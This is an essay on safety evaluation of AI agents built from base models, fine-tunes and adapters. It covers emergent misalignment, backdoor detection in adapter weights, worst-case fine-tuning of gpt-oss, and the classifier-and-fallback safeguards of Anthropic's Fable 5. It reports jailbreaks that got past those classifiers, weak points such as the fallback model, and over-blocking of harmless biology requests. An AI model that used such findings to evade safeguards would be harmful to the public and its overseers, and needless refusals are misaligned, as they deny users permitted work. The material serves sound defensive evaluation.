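A larger study, *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025), supports the view that the base model matters a great deal. It analysed 235 harmless fine-tunes of four models, made with LoRA and three other lightweight methods. The average safety score fell by 2.58 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. Only Gemma became significantly less safe on average. Llama, which started at 94, was fairly stable, while Mistral, which started at 55, varied most. LoRA tended to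 reduce safety less than two of the other methods.

These averages leave out 19 fine-tunes that had lost much of their ability to hold a conversation, so they describe fine-tuning that went reasonably well. They also don't show changes in particular hazards. Results changed significantly in five of 11 categories of harmful request and got worse in four of those five, including fraud and privacy violations. A developer who retests a fine-tune should therefore look at each hazard separately.

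Retesting in only one language can also miss a problem. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, translated 1,000 harmless examples into eight languages and evaluated 357 models. After training in Portuguese, a Gemma model with 4 billion weights complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. When tested in English, that model generally complied less often after training in other languages. An English test would have suggested that the fine-tune was at least as safe as its base.

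Developers can try to repair a fine-tune, but the repaired version is another model to test. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tried SafeLoRA, which adjusts a trained adapter to preserve the model's original safety behaviour. It usually helped, but sometimes greatly reduced accuracy. For Qwen 8B trained on science, the most accurate repaired version gave harmful replies to 9.7% of requests, up from 5.7% without the repair. *SafeGene* (2026) describes a reusable safety adapter for fine-tunes. Across five model families, ordinary fine-tuning had raised average compliance with harmful requests from 32% to 40%, and the adapter lowered it to 28%. Adding an adapter can therefore make a model safer, so the configuration with the most adapters isn't necessarily the most dangerous.

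### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one subject can change its behaviour on very different ones. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code. In Fraser and colleagues' summary, the model became misaligned on a range of unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) later reported in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that narrow training produces broad misalignment, but that its extent varies by question. They could partly predict which questions would produce misaligned answers from the model's internal activity on those questions before the training. If that holds up, evaluators might be able to choose more revealing questions in advance.

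These experiments show why testing a fine-tune only on its own task is inadequate. A company that tests a coding fine-tune only on coding might find the insecure code, but it would learn nothing about how the model advises people on other subjects. A few extra questions could also miss the problem, because the effect is uneven. The experiments don't show that a fine-tune trained on customer-service replies will turn hostile, because insecure code is not harmless data.

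One response is to have an AI agent investigate the fine-tune. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), the agent receives the base model, the fine-tune and the training data, and rates the risk from 0 to 10. Its instructions include checking whether any misalignment stays within one subject or spreads to others. Access to the training data helps because the data can point to problems that a fixed set of questions would miss.

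Whether the base model passed a test of knowledge or of behaviour also matters. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes blending instruction-tuned models with the earlier versions they were tuned from. As the share of the earlier version increased, scores on a test of toxic language got worse, but scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, staying between 60% and 62% for a Qwen model. A base model's lack of dangerous knowledge may therefore be better evidence about its fine-tunes than its good behaviour is, provided the new training doesn't supply that knowledge.

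### Testing the most dangerous fine-tune

A model that refuses to answer can look as though it lacks dangerous knowledge. OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it was preparing to release the weights of gpt-oss. Anyone with the weights could fine-tune the model, and OpenAI couldn't test every version people might make. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make the most dangerous version themselves. They reasoned that if that version was below the danger threshold, weaker ones would be too.

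They removed the model's refusals and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking. Then they compared the results with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High level for both hazards, and with three models whose weights were already public: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The extra training made a large difference in biology. On one test the original gpt-oss model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version did better than the human experts, so treating the zero as a pass would have been very misleading. But the fine-tuned model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's biology tests, by one point, and did worse on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528. The training produced little improvement in hacking, where every version of gpt-oss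 scored below o3.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available to the public. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The argument depends on who might do the fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled team with good infrastructure and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They acknowledged that more data, better tools or further basic training might have produced a more dangerous version. A search for the worst fine-tune gives a lower bound on how dangerous a model can become, and it works as an upper bound only if nobody else can make a much more dangerous version.

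OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training but tested the other public models without any, so the comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. But Wallace and colleagues warned that small gains can accumulate across a series of releases, as they can across a chain of fine-tunes.

An agent's developer could use one worst-case test per hazard to cover every fine-tune and adapter built on a base model. But only a pass is useful, because if the worst version is above the threshold, the developer still doesn't know whether its customer-service fine-tune is. Such failures have probably become more common as base models have improved. The method also suits capabilities better than behaviour, since testing a model trained to excel at biology gives little evidence about whether a coding fine-tune will deceive its users.

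### Adapters tested one at a time

When an agent loads two adapters together, their changes usually add up:

W = W₀ + A₁B₁ + A₂B₂

Testing a model with each of two adapters separately (W₀ + A₁B₁ and W₀ + A₂B₂) does not test it with both applied together (W₀ + A₁B₁ + A₂B₂). *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a merged model may show unsafe behaviour that none of its parts showed alone.

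Even ordinary adapters can interfere with one another. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, combined four public adapters, for maths, code, general language tasks and medicine, on a Llama model with 8 billion weights:

| | School maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| No adapters | 70.7% | 62.8% |
| All four at full strength | 60.3% | 44.5% |
| All four at half strength | 70.5% | 56.1% |

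Some of the adapters also lowered scores when used alone, so combining them doesn't account for the whole loss. But the table shows that each adapter's strength is part of the configuration, so a test at half strength would reveal little about how the same files behave at full strength.

*HiP-LoRA* (2026) reports a similar problem. Under one common merging method, scores fell by an average of 13.8 points with standard adapters and 4.7 points with adapters trained under limits on how far they could change the model's most sensitive parts.

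These experiments measured ability, not safety. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals after merging a harmless maths adapter into each of three models and testing them on 400 harmful requests. Before the merge, Qwen complied with 20% of the requests and Llama with 17%. Neither got worse afterwards, and their apparent improvement was largely a scoring error. Mistral's compliance rose from 48% to between 51% and 65%, depending on the settings. This resembles the results for fine-tunes, where the base models with the weakest safety behaviour were also the least predictable.

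The maths experiment added only one adapter at a time, though, so it doesn't show how often harmless adapters weaken refusals when an agent loads two or three together.

### What a check of the files can show

Some problems can be found without running the model. Aharon and colleagues checked whether each adapter was made for the exact model it would be used on, and whether it changed the weights enough to matter. Only 7.5% of 80 randomly chosen public adapters met both conditions. Of those that would load, 66% were made for a different base model.

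One adapter advertised for coding changed the weights so little that it had no practical effect. It would pass any safety test that the base model passed, but the result would not be evidence about coding adapters in general. Another was made for Llama 3, not Llama 3.1. Including defective adapters like these roughly doubled the loss in maths from merging at full strength, to 21.7 points. Aharon and colleagues point out that an adapter can meet both conditions and still be harmful.

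Other checks look for signs of harm in the weights. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) made 38 adapters for one small Llama model, some of them deliberately harmful. A classifier given only the weights separated harmful adapters from healthy ones perfectly when it was trained on examples made by the same method. When Paul applied it to harmful adapters made by a method absent from its training data, it rated every one of them healthier than every harmful adapter made by the method it was trained on.

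That failure is less alarming because the unfamiliar adapters had broken the model's ability to write coherent text. But the perfect score is also less impressive, since it came from only 11 test adapters. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a larger trial on three small models, which used 400 harmless adapters per model to establish what normal weights look like. A developer would still have to calibrate the check for each base model and perhaps for each training method. These checks can help a developer decide which adapters to test first or reject outright, but finding nothing suspicious is too weak as evidence to count as a pass.

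Documentation could make some of this easier. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Nearly all had a model card, but about a quarter had no safety-specific information, and developers often couldn't tell where a model's safety behaviour had come from. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would record a model's ancestors and how evaluators tested it.

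### Twenty-four configurations

Suppose an agent can run on three models and load any combination of three adapters on each. Each adapter is either on or off, so each model has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations, including no adapters, and the agent has 24 configurations in total. Each additional adapter doubles that total, so ten adapters would give 3,072.

Testing all 24 configurations is possible, but at a threshold of 0.1% it would take 71,880 trials, because each configuration needs 2,995 without a failure. A safe agent would also rarely pass. If each configuration has an 80% chance of passing and the tests are independent, all 24 would pass only 0.5% of the time, compared with 26% for the six in the earlier example.

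The developer could test each adapter alone and each pair, on the assumption that a hazard needing three adapters at once is unlikely. With three adapters, this still covers 21 of the 24 configurations, but with ten it would reduce 3,072 configurations to 168. The assumption is plausible, but none of the merging experiments described here tested it for safety.

Some agents have too many possible configurations to list in advance. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) describes a system that chooses 20 adapters for each input and merges them with weights that also depend on the input. A library of 100 adapters would allow more than 500 billion billion sets of 20, before counting the different weights.

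The developer could instead test only the configurations people use most. If six of the 24 configurations account for 99% of logged sessions, testing only those would cut the trials to 17,970. But if the agent runs a million sessions a month, 10,000 of them would still use untested configurations. Those sessions could also be riskier than average, because someone looking for a weakness may try unusual combinations. Usage can also change, for instance when the developer alters the rule that decides which adapter to load.

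It is safer to test those six and stop the agent from loading anything else. The list of permitted configurations should identify the exact weight files, the strength of each adapter and the safeguards, since a change to any of them can change the result. The developer should also try to make the agent load a forbidden configuration, because the restriction is now one of the agent's safeguards. Users lose some flexibility, but the developer can test another configuration and add it to the list if enough people need it.

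This works only while the developer controls what the agent loads. A company that publishes its weights can't stop anyone from adding an adapter, so it has more reason to run a worst-case test like OpenAI's.

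## Claude Fable 5: one product that switches between models

An agent with a fixed list of permitted configurations may still switch between them as it works. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, switches between models depending on what the user asks. Most requests go to what was then Anthropic's most capable model, and requests that look risky can go to a weaker one.

### One set of weights under two names

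Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5 was at first available only to vetted partners that defend critical software, while Fable 5 was for everyone and had extra safeguards. Classifiers check every Fable request for four subjects: hacking, biology and chemistry, the development of leading AI models, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

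Fable handles flagged requests differently depending on how the user reaches it. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Companies that connect their own software to Fable get a refusal with a reason, unless they have turned on the switch to Opus. An agent built on Fable can therefore run on one model or two, depending on its developer's choice of setting. Anthropic also said in its launch announcement that it planned a version for selected biologists, without the biology safeguards but with the hacking safeguards. These are all separate configurations, although none involves a new fine-tune.

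Anthropic has kept the two-version design. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes both versions as the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong hacking and biology safeguards and is open to all users. Organisations in security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

### Hidden limits, possibly including adapters

At launch, Fable handled requests about developing leading AI models differently from other requests. According to the original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), Fable would not switch models or tell the user. Anthropic would instead limit its effectiveness through methods such as "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Steering vectors are added to a model's internal activity, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning includes LoRA adapters. Anthropic expected to limit about 0.03% of traffic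 this way. It gave the methods only as examples, so it is unclear whether it used an adapter.

*Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes sharp criticism of the policy from researchers and developers. Anthropic reversed it within two days, and flagged requests on this subject now visibly fall back to an Opus model. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic said that visible safeguards must be robust because people can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives. It warned Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

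Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues from this episode that a company can't guarantee a model's behaviour through training alone, because it can still change that behaviour when the model runs. Hidden changes also undermine testing, because an evaluator who got a poor answer about AI training could not have told whether the model lacked the ability or Anthropic had limited it. With visible fallback, the evaluator can at least tell which model answered.

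### Why the worst-verdict rule misjudges Fable

Anthropic found it difficult to say whether Mythos 5 could significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, and treated it as if it could. It concluded that the model fell short of the threshold for new kinds of weapon, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. For hacking, it put Mythos 5 in the lower of its two risk tiers but still considered it too capable to release to everyone without more safeguards.

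In one test, Mythos 5 and the fallback model, Opus 4.8, each had 250 attempts to turn known browser crashes into working attacks. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of its attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%.

Suppose a developer sets the limit for this test at 20%. Under the worst-verdict rule, Fable fails because it contains the Mythos weights. But a user can get the stronger model's help with an attack only if the classifier misses the request. If the classifier catches 95% of dangerous requests, 5% reach the stronger model. The table applies that split to 1,000 attempts, using the measured success rates. It includes Opus 5, which Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports as succeeding in 52.4% of attempts at the same test.

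| Arrangement | Attempts that reach the stronger model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 with no classifier | 1,000 | 884 |
| Flagged attempts go to Opus 5 | 50 | 542 |
| Flagged attempts go to Opus 4.8 | 50 | 128 |
| Flagged attempts get no answer | 50 | 44 |
| Opus 4.8 alone | 0 | 88 |

With Opus 4.8 as the fallback, 12.8% of attempts succeed, so Fable passes. The worst-verdict rule gives the wrong answer because it includes the verdict on the bare weights, which Fable's users can't run. The rule would work if evaluators applied it only to the configurations those users can reach.

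These numbers are rough. The test measured what the models can do without safeguards, but Opus 4.8 has some of its own. The table also assumes that the classifier flags an attempt before the stronger model has done anything useful.

Anthropic concluded that Fable gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8, and it did not report separate hacking scores for Fable. Fable therefore passes by comparison with Opus 4.8, and that result holds only if the classifiers catch almost every attack. At a 95% catch rate, Fable would allow about 40 more successful attacks per 1,000 attempts than Opus 4.8 alone. On another hacking test, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, or 99.3%. At that rate, the difference would be about six per 1,000.

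### Which requests does the classifier miss?

The 95% figure doesn't show which dangerous requests the classifier misses. Suppose 50 of 1,000 dangerous requests could lead to a catastrophe and the other 950 to lesser harm. If the classifier catches 95% of each kind, it misses two or three of the 50. If it catches all 950 and misses all 50, its sensitivity is still 95%, but it gives no protection against a catastrophe.

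The classifier therefore needs its own sensitivity test, with separate results for the most dangerous requests. To show that it misses fewer than 5% of those requests, evaluators would need to test it on 59 independent examples and find that it catches all of them.

With 407 of 410 runs caught, the miss rate could be as high as 1.9% if the runs were independent. It could be higher still, because the runs covered only 41 software flaws, with ten runs on each. The classifiers also took an average of 27 turns to flag a run, so a run that counts as caught can include a lot of work by the stronger model. That work may have achieved little, since Anthropic reported that Fable made no progress on its hacking tests when the classifiers blocked flagged requests, though those tests did not involve attempts to evade the safeguards.

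Most of the evidence from deliberate attacks suggests that the requests the classifiers missed were mainly the less dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin": the classifiers are designed to flag many requests that are probably harmless. A request they miss is therefore more likely to come from this margin than from the most dangerous group. In one internal test, an automated attacker got Fable to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. Anthropic considered the 5% a minor weakness because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

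Amazon researchers found another gap soon after the launch. On 12 June, the US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models. Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could do everything the researchers had got Fable to do. If so, users could have got anything this gap exposed from the fallback model.

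Other results were less reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute got Fable to answer single hacking questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get Fable to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it through long tasks. The institute was still testing when Anthropic released the model. Another outside group, Trajectory Labs, spent five days adapting its method to the launch version, then exploited a browser flaw using Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable's.

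The risk also depends on whether the classifier's misses are independent. Suppose an attack takes three dangerous requests and the classifier misses 5% of requests. If the misses are independent, all three requests get through about once in 8,000 attempts. If whatever gets one request through also works for the other two, all three get through once in 20 attempts. This is why Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks. A public contest with about 100,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak, but the contestants were attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable itself.

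That difference matters because part of the hacking safeguard is specific to each model. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. As in HIV testing, the first stage has to be very sensitive. If the probe catches 98% of dangerous requests and the second stage confirms 97% of those, the two together catch 95%. A developer who fine-tuned the underlying model would have to test the probe again, because the training could change the activity the probe reads.

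### What reaches the fallback model

Anthropic reported at launch that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 sessions are dangerous, and that the classifiers flag 5,000 sessions, including 95 of the dangerous ones:

| | Sessions | Dangerous | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% |
| Stay with the stronger model | 95,000 | 5 | 0.005% |
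| Go to Opus 4.8 | 5,000 | 95 | 1.9% |

The prior probability that a session is dangerous is 0.1% if Opus 4.8 serves the general public, but 1.9% if it serves as Fable's fallback. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 gave harmless answers to about 97.5% of harmful requests. If it answers the other 2.5% harmfully and each dangerous session contains one harmful request, it will give two or three harmful answers per 100,000 sessions with the general public and about 48 per 100,000 as a fallback. If the limit were 10 per 100,000, Opus 4.8 would pass for general use but fail as Fable's fallback.

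Routing doesn't create dangerous requests, so Opus 4.8 would give about as many harmful answers if it handled only the 5,000 flagged sessions (2.4) as if it handled all 100,000 (2.5). It is therefore better to set the fallback's limit per dangerous request than per session. A limit per session would need recalculating whenever the classifier improved. For example, if Anthropic reduced the flagged sessions from 5,000 to 1,000 without missing any more dangerous ones, 9.5% of the fallback's sessions would be dangerous.

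Even the rate per dangerous request may differ from the rate in the original test. As the fallback, Opus 4.8 receives the requests that a classifier can recognise, and these may also be easier for it to refuse. But it may also take over a long task that the stronger model has begun, and a test that starts Opus 4.8 on a fresh task doesn't cover that. In its risk assessment, Anthropic described Fable's behaviour as generally a mixture of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's. Evaluators therefore also need to test Fable with its safeguards on, as Anthropic did in part of its alignment assessment.

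The choice of fallback also affects the result. The Fable 5 system card specified "the most recent Claude Opus model", which in July became Opus 5. By August, flagged biology requests were going to Opus 5, but Anthropic still sent flagged hacking requests to Opus 4.8 when it released Fable 5.1 in September. In the earlier table, using Opus 5 would have raised the number of successful attacks from 128 to 542. Opus 5 also has its own classifiers and passes flagged hacking requests to Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Any report of a pass for Fable should therefore include the exact fallback model for each subject.

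A fallback model can also be the weak point. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model.

### What the diversions cost legitimate users

In the example with 100,000 sessions, 4,905 of the 5,000 flagged sessions are harmless, so 98% of the diversions are false alarms even though the classifiers' specificity is about 95%. The actual share of false alarms depends on how many sessions are dangerous, which Anthropic has not reported.

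An average over all sessions also hides large differences between users. Fable launched with almost all biology queries blocked, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), so its specificity within biology was close to zero. Osmani, a software engineer, lists harmless examples, including code with a variable called "DNA" and a question about Fable's favourite lobe-finned fish. An update on 7 August cut biology diversions by about 85%, though Fable still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but its announcement gave no figure for sensitivity, so outsiders can't tell whether the update let more dangerous requests through.

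The hacking classifier that Anthropic added after Amazon's report flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic said that Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch. It still scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. paddo attributes the gap to hacking safeguards that triggered on unrelated tasks.

Refusal tests can miss harmless requests that are diverted to Opus 4.8. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless requests, compared with 0.35% for Opus 4.8. But the test counted a request as refused only if it got no real answer, so it would not count one that Opus 4.8 answered after a diversion. Evaluators should report diversions separately.

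A diversion is still better for the user than a refusal, because the user gets an answer from a capable model, so it is reasonable to divert requests on slight suspicion. If letting a dangerous request through is 1,000 times as bad as diverting a harmless one, it makes sense to divert any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, though a question about a favourite fish surely falls below that threshold.

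### Verdicts for the weights, the configuration and the product

Evaluators should give the weights a verdict based on what the model can do without safeguards. This verdict determines how well Anthropic must protect the weights from theft and who may use Mythos 5. Fable's classifiers can't improve the verdict, because they wouldn't restrict someone who had stolen the weights. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting access to the model's full biological abilities.

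The verdict on whether harm can get through applies to the whole configuration, which includes the weights, the version of each classifier, the fallback model and the settings. Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards in June, before the relaunch on 1 July and again in August. After each change, the safeguards needed a new test, but what the weights could do needed retesting only if the weights had also changed.

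The product's verdict should cover every configuration that its customers can reach. The worst-verdict rule is appropriate here because someone who wants to cause harm can choose the least protected configuration. For Fable 5, the verdict should cover both the apps, where Opus 4.8 takes over flagged requests, and direct connections, where a flagged request may get no answer. Mythos 5 needs a separate product verdict that counts the vetting of its users as one of its safeguards.

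On the public evidence at launch, the verdict on Fable for hacking was inconclusive. The classifiers had done very well in ordinary tests, but the UK AI Security Institute was making progress against them and had not finished. A company that builds an agent on Fable also needs a verdict on its own set-up. Turning on the fallback adds a second model to the agent, so the company's tests should then include tasks that begin on one model and end on the other.

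## One example agent under six combining rules

Once a company has decided which configurations a verdict must cover, it still needs a rule for combining their results. TTCN-3, a programming language for testing phones, networks and other communications equipment, has such a rule built in. ETSI, the European standards body that maintains the language, sets out how it handles verdicts in standard ES 201 873-1 (ETSI, 2021).

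### Verdicts that can only get worse

A TTCN-3 test can run several components at once, and each keeps its own verdict. The verdict starts at "none" and can become pass, inconclusive or fail. In its glossary, ETSI reserves "inconclusive" for results that justify neither a pass nor a fail. When a component gets a new result, its verdict changes as follows:

| Verdict so far | New result: pass | Inconclusive | Fail | None |
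|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Inconclusive | Fail | None |
| Pass | Pass | Inconclusive | Fail | Pass |
| Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Fail | Inconclusive |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A component's verdict can therefore get worse but never better. The whole test also has a verdict, which is updated using the same table as each component finishes. This is the worst-verdict rule, with "none" treated as less severe than a pass. A pass that follows an inconclusive result changes nothing, so engineers who want a retest to count have to run it before recording a verdict or restart the whole test.

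A fifth verdict, error, means that the test itself broke down, and it outranks a fail. This is reasonable for telecom equipment, because an engineer can repair the test and run it again, but it would be a poor choice for an agent. If one configuration failed and the test software then crashed on another, the overall verdict would be an error, and anyone who saw only that verdict would not know about the fail.

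"None" is a bigger problem for the example agent. Nobody has tested the fine-tune with the adapter, so its verdict would stay at "none", and three passes and a "none" combine to give a pass. TTCN-3's command for checking that all components have finished has a similar gap, because it considers only components that the test has started. ETSI closes the gap in one of its examples by recording a fail when a component shuts down without a verdict. A developer could be less strict and record an inconclusive result for any configuration that still has no verdict when testing ends.

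### Three configurations with invented figures

Leave the untested configuration aside for now, and suppose the agent can run only the base model, the fine-tune, and the base model with the adapter. The agent is hazardous if at least one of them is. Vets define an infected herd in the same way, for example in *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland*. Suppose also that at most one configuration is hazardous, that the tests err independently, and that each test gives these results:

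| | Fail | Inconclusive | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous configuration | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Safe configuration | 5% | 10% | 85% |

A fail then multiplies the odds that a configuration is hazardous by 16, and a pass divides them by 17. An inconclusive result multiplies them by 1.5, so it is weak evidence of a hazard.

If an inconclusive result counts as a fail, the developer clears the agent only when all three configurations pass. A hazardous agent has one hazardous configuration and two safe ones, so

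sensitivity = 1 − 0.05 × 0.85² = 96.4%

specificity = 0.85³ = 61.4%

If an inconclusive result counts as a pass, the developer clears the agent whenever no test ends in a fail. The chance of that is 20% for a hazardous configuration and 95% for a safe one:

sensitivity = 1 − 0.20 × 0.95² = 82.0%

specificity = 0.95³ = 85.7%

The developer could also run each inconclusive test once more and count a second inconclusive result as a fail. A safe configuration then passes 85% + 10% × 85% = 93.5% of the time and a hazardous one 5.75% of the time. These are the results for all six rules:

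| Rule | Hazardous agents blocked (sensitivity) | Safe agents cleared (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| Count inconclusive as fail | 96.4% | 61.4% |
| Count inconclusive as pass | 82.0% | 85.7% |
| Drop inconclusive results | 82.0% | 85.7% |
| Retest once, then count as fail | 95.0% | 81.7% |
| Block only if two of three fail | 7.9% | 99.3% |
| Worst verdict | 82.0%, and 14.4% on hold | 61.4%, and 24.3% on hold |

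### Dropping results and putting agents on hold

Dropping inconclusive results leads to the same decisions as counting them as passes, because either way only a fail blocks the agent. (If all three results are inconclusive, none remain, and the table assumes that the developer clears the agent.) But dropping them makes the test look more accurate than it is. Without them, the test fails 80 of every 85 hazardous configurations and passes 85 of every 90 safe ones, so it seems about 94% accurate on both.

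A developer who relied on those figures would expect to miss 5% of hazardous agents but would miss 18%. The 5% figure would be right only if someone reran every inconclusive test until it produced a pass or a fail.

Agent benchmarks treat inconclusive runs differently. *HarnessRisk* (2026) excludes runs that end in an empty answer, a service error or a verdict its software can't read, so that an outage doesn't count as a safe refusal. This is sensible when the breakdown is unrelated to the hazard. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) marks a run "NA" when neither pass nor fail applies, but divides passes by the total number of tasks, so an NA lowers the score as much as a fail does. A safe configuration from the example would have a pass rate of 94% by the first method and 85% by the second.

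The worst-verdict rule keeps inconclusive results visible by putting the agent on hold. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) describes a similar category for safety-critical engineering. Some calculations gave favourable stress figures but lacked the required evidence that they had converged on a stable answer, so they were marked "ADJUDICATE" instead of passing. The part of the project that ran this evaluation still recorded a pass, because it had applied the criteria as specified. Readers of a summary that lists only passes can therefore mistake a properly run test for proof that the system is safe.

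A hold's usefulness depends on the follow-up. The rule is the same as counting inconclusive results as fails if the developer never returns to the agents on hold, or as passes if it releases them in the meantime.

### Why a vote fails

The two-of-three rule lets through more than nine in ten hazardous agents. The hazardous configuration usually fails its test, but the two safe ones usually don't, and the rule blocks an agent only if two fail. Even with a perfect test of the hazardous configuration, the developer would block only 9.8% of hazardous agents, because at least one safe configuration would still have to fail through a false alarm.

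Voting works well when all the votes concern the same thing. Böttcher and Felder consider three tests for bowel cancer. The least sensitive catches 73% of cases, and the least specific clears 80% of healthy people. They report that a majority of the three has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98% (their inputs give 97%). *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) uses a majority vote of five AI judges to decide whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. If any judge gives no usable answer, the result is undefined, even if the other four agree.

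A vote across different subjects can also work if the hazard spreads between them. *Strategies for screening young stock for antibodies* (Humphry, Reeves and Gunn, 2018) examines how to detect a viral disease in cattle herds by testing a few young animals. A Dutch scheme treats a herd as infected only if at least two of five animals have antibodies. This is reasonable because one infected animal exposes many others. In a study the paper cites, 87% of animals had antibodies in herds with a known carrier, compared with 43% in herds where nobody found one.

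Some hazards do spread through an agent this way. If the base model is hazardous and the other two configurations inherit the hazard, the two-of-three rule catches 89.6% of these agents. But a developer can't assume that every hazard is inherited, since fine-tuning or an adapter can create one that the base model lacks. A rule that counts inconclusive results as passes and blocks the agent on a single fail would catch 99.2% of agents with the inherited hazard and 82.0% of agents with only one hazardous configuration.

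### When a retest helps

Retesting looks like the best compromise in the table. Compared with counting every inconclusive result as a fail, it clears 20 percentage points more of the safe agents and misses only 1.4 points more of the hazardous ones. A safe agent needs an average of only 0.3 extra tests. How the developer counts a second inconclusive result matters less than how it would have counted the first. Counting the second as a pass would give a sensitivity of 92.9% and a specificity of 84.4%.

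All this assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first. If whatever made the first result inconclusive is still there, the retest will be inconclusive too, and the extra tests will leave the figures at the original 96.4% and 61.4%. If the cause persists half the time, the figures are 95.7% and 71.1%.

Developers should find the cause of an inconclusive result before they rerun the test, because a crashed server is unlikely to crash again at the same point, but a saturated test will still be saturated. TTCN-3 can record the cause as a reason attached to the verdict, but a later verdict without a reason erases the earlier reason.

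### Twenty configurations

A rule that works for agents with three configurations can block nearly every safe agent with 20. If inconclusive results count as fails, 4% of safe agents with 20 configurations are cleared (0.85²⁰). If they count as passes, 36% are cleared (0.95²⁰).

False alarms accumulate here as they did in Mandell's example of 12 blood tests. In *Interpretating Normal Values and Reference Ranges for Laboratory Tests*, Doles, Mon and colleagues (2025) calculate that a healthy person who takes 20 such tests has a 35.8% chance of getting only normal results.

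Large herds need very specific tests for the same reason. *Successful Application of the Gamma-Interferon Assay in a Bovine Tuberculosis Eradication Program* bases its calculation on herds of French fighting bulls averaging 76 animals. With a specificity of 99% per animal, only 47% of healthy herds would have no positive result. The calculation also assumes three infected animals per herd, which gives three chances to detect the disease, compared with one chance for an agent with one hazardous configuration.

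When inconclusive results count as passes, the agent's sensitivity rises from 82.0% with three configurations to 92.5% with 20, but only because there are more safe configurations that can raise false alarms. The test of the hazardous configuration still catches only 80% of hazards. The developer may therefore block a hazardous agent because a safe configuration failed. If it then removes that configuration and releases the others, it releases the hazardous one.

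Clearing 80% of safe agents with 20 configurations would require each safe configuration to pass 98.9% of the time, so fails and inconclusive results could make up only 1.1% of the total instead of 15%. The problem is smaller if related configurations tend to get the same result, but each extra test then adds less information.

### How much worse is a miss?

The best rule depends on how common hazardous agents are and how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 agents are hazardous:

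| Rule | Hazardous agents cleared | Safe agents blocked | On hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count inconclusive as fail | 4 | 347 | 0 |
| Count as pass, or drop | 18 | 128 | 0 |
| Retest once, then count as fail | 5 | 164 | 0 |
| Block only if two of three fail | 92 | 7 | 0 |
| Worst verdict | 4 | 128 | 14 hazardous, 219 safe |

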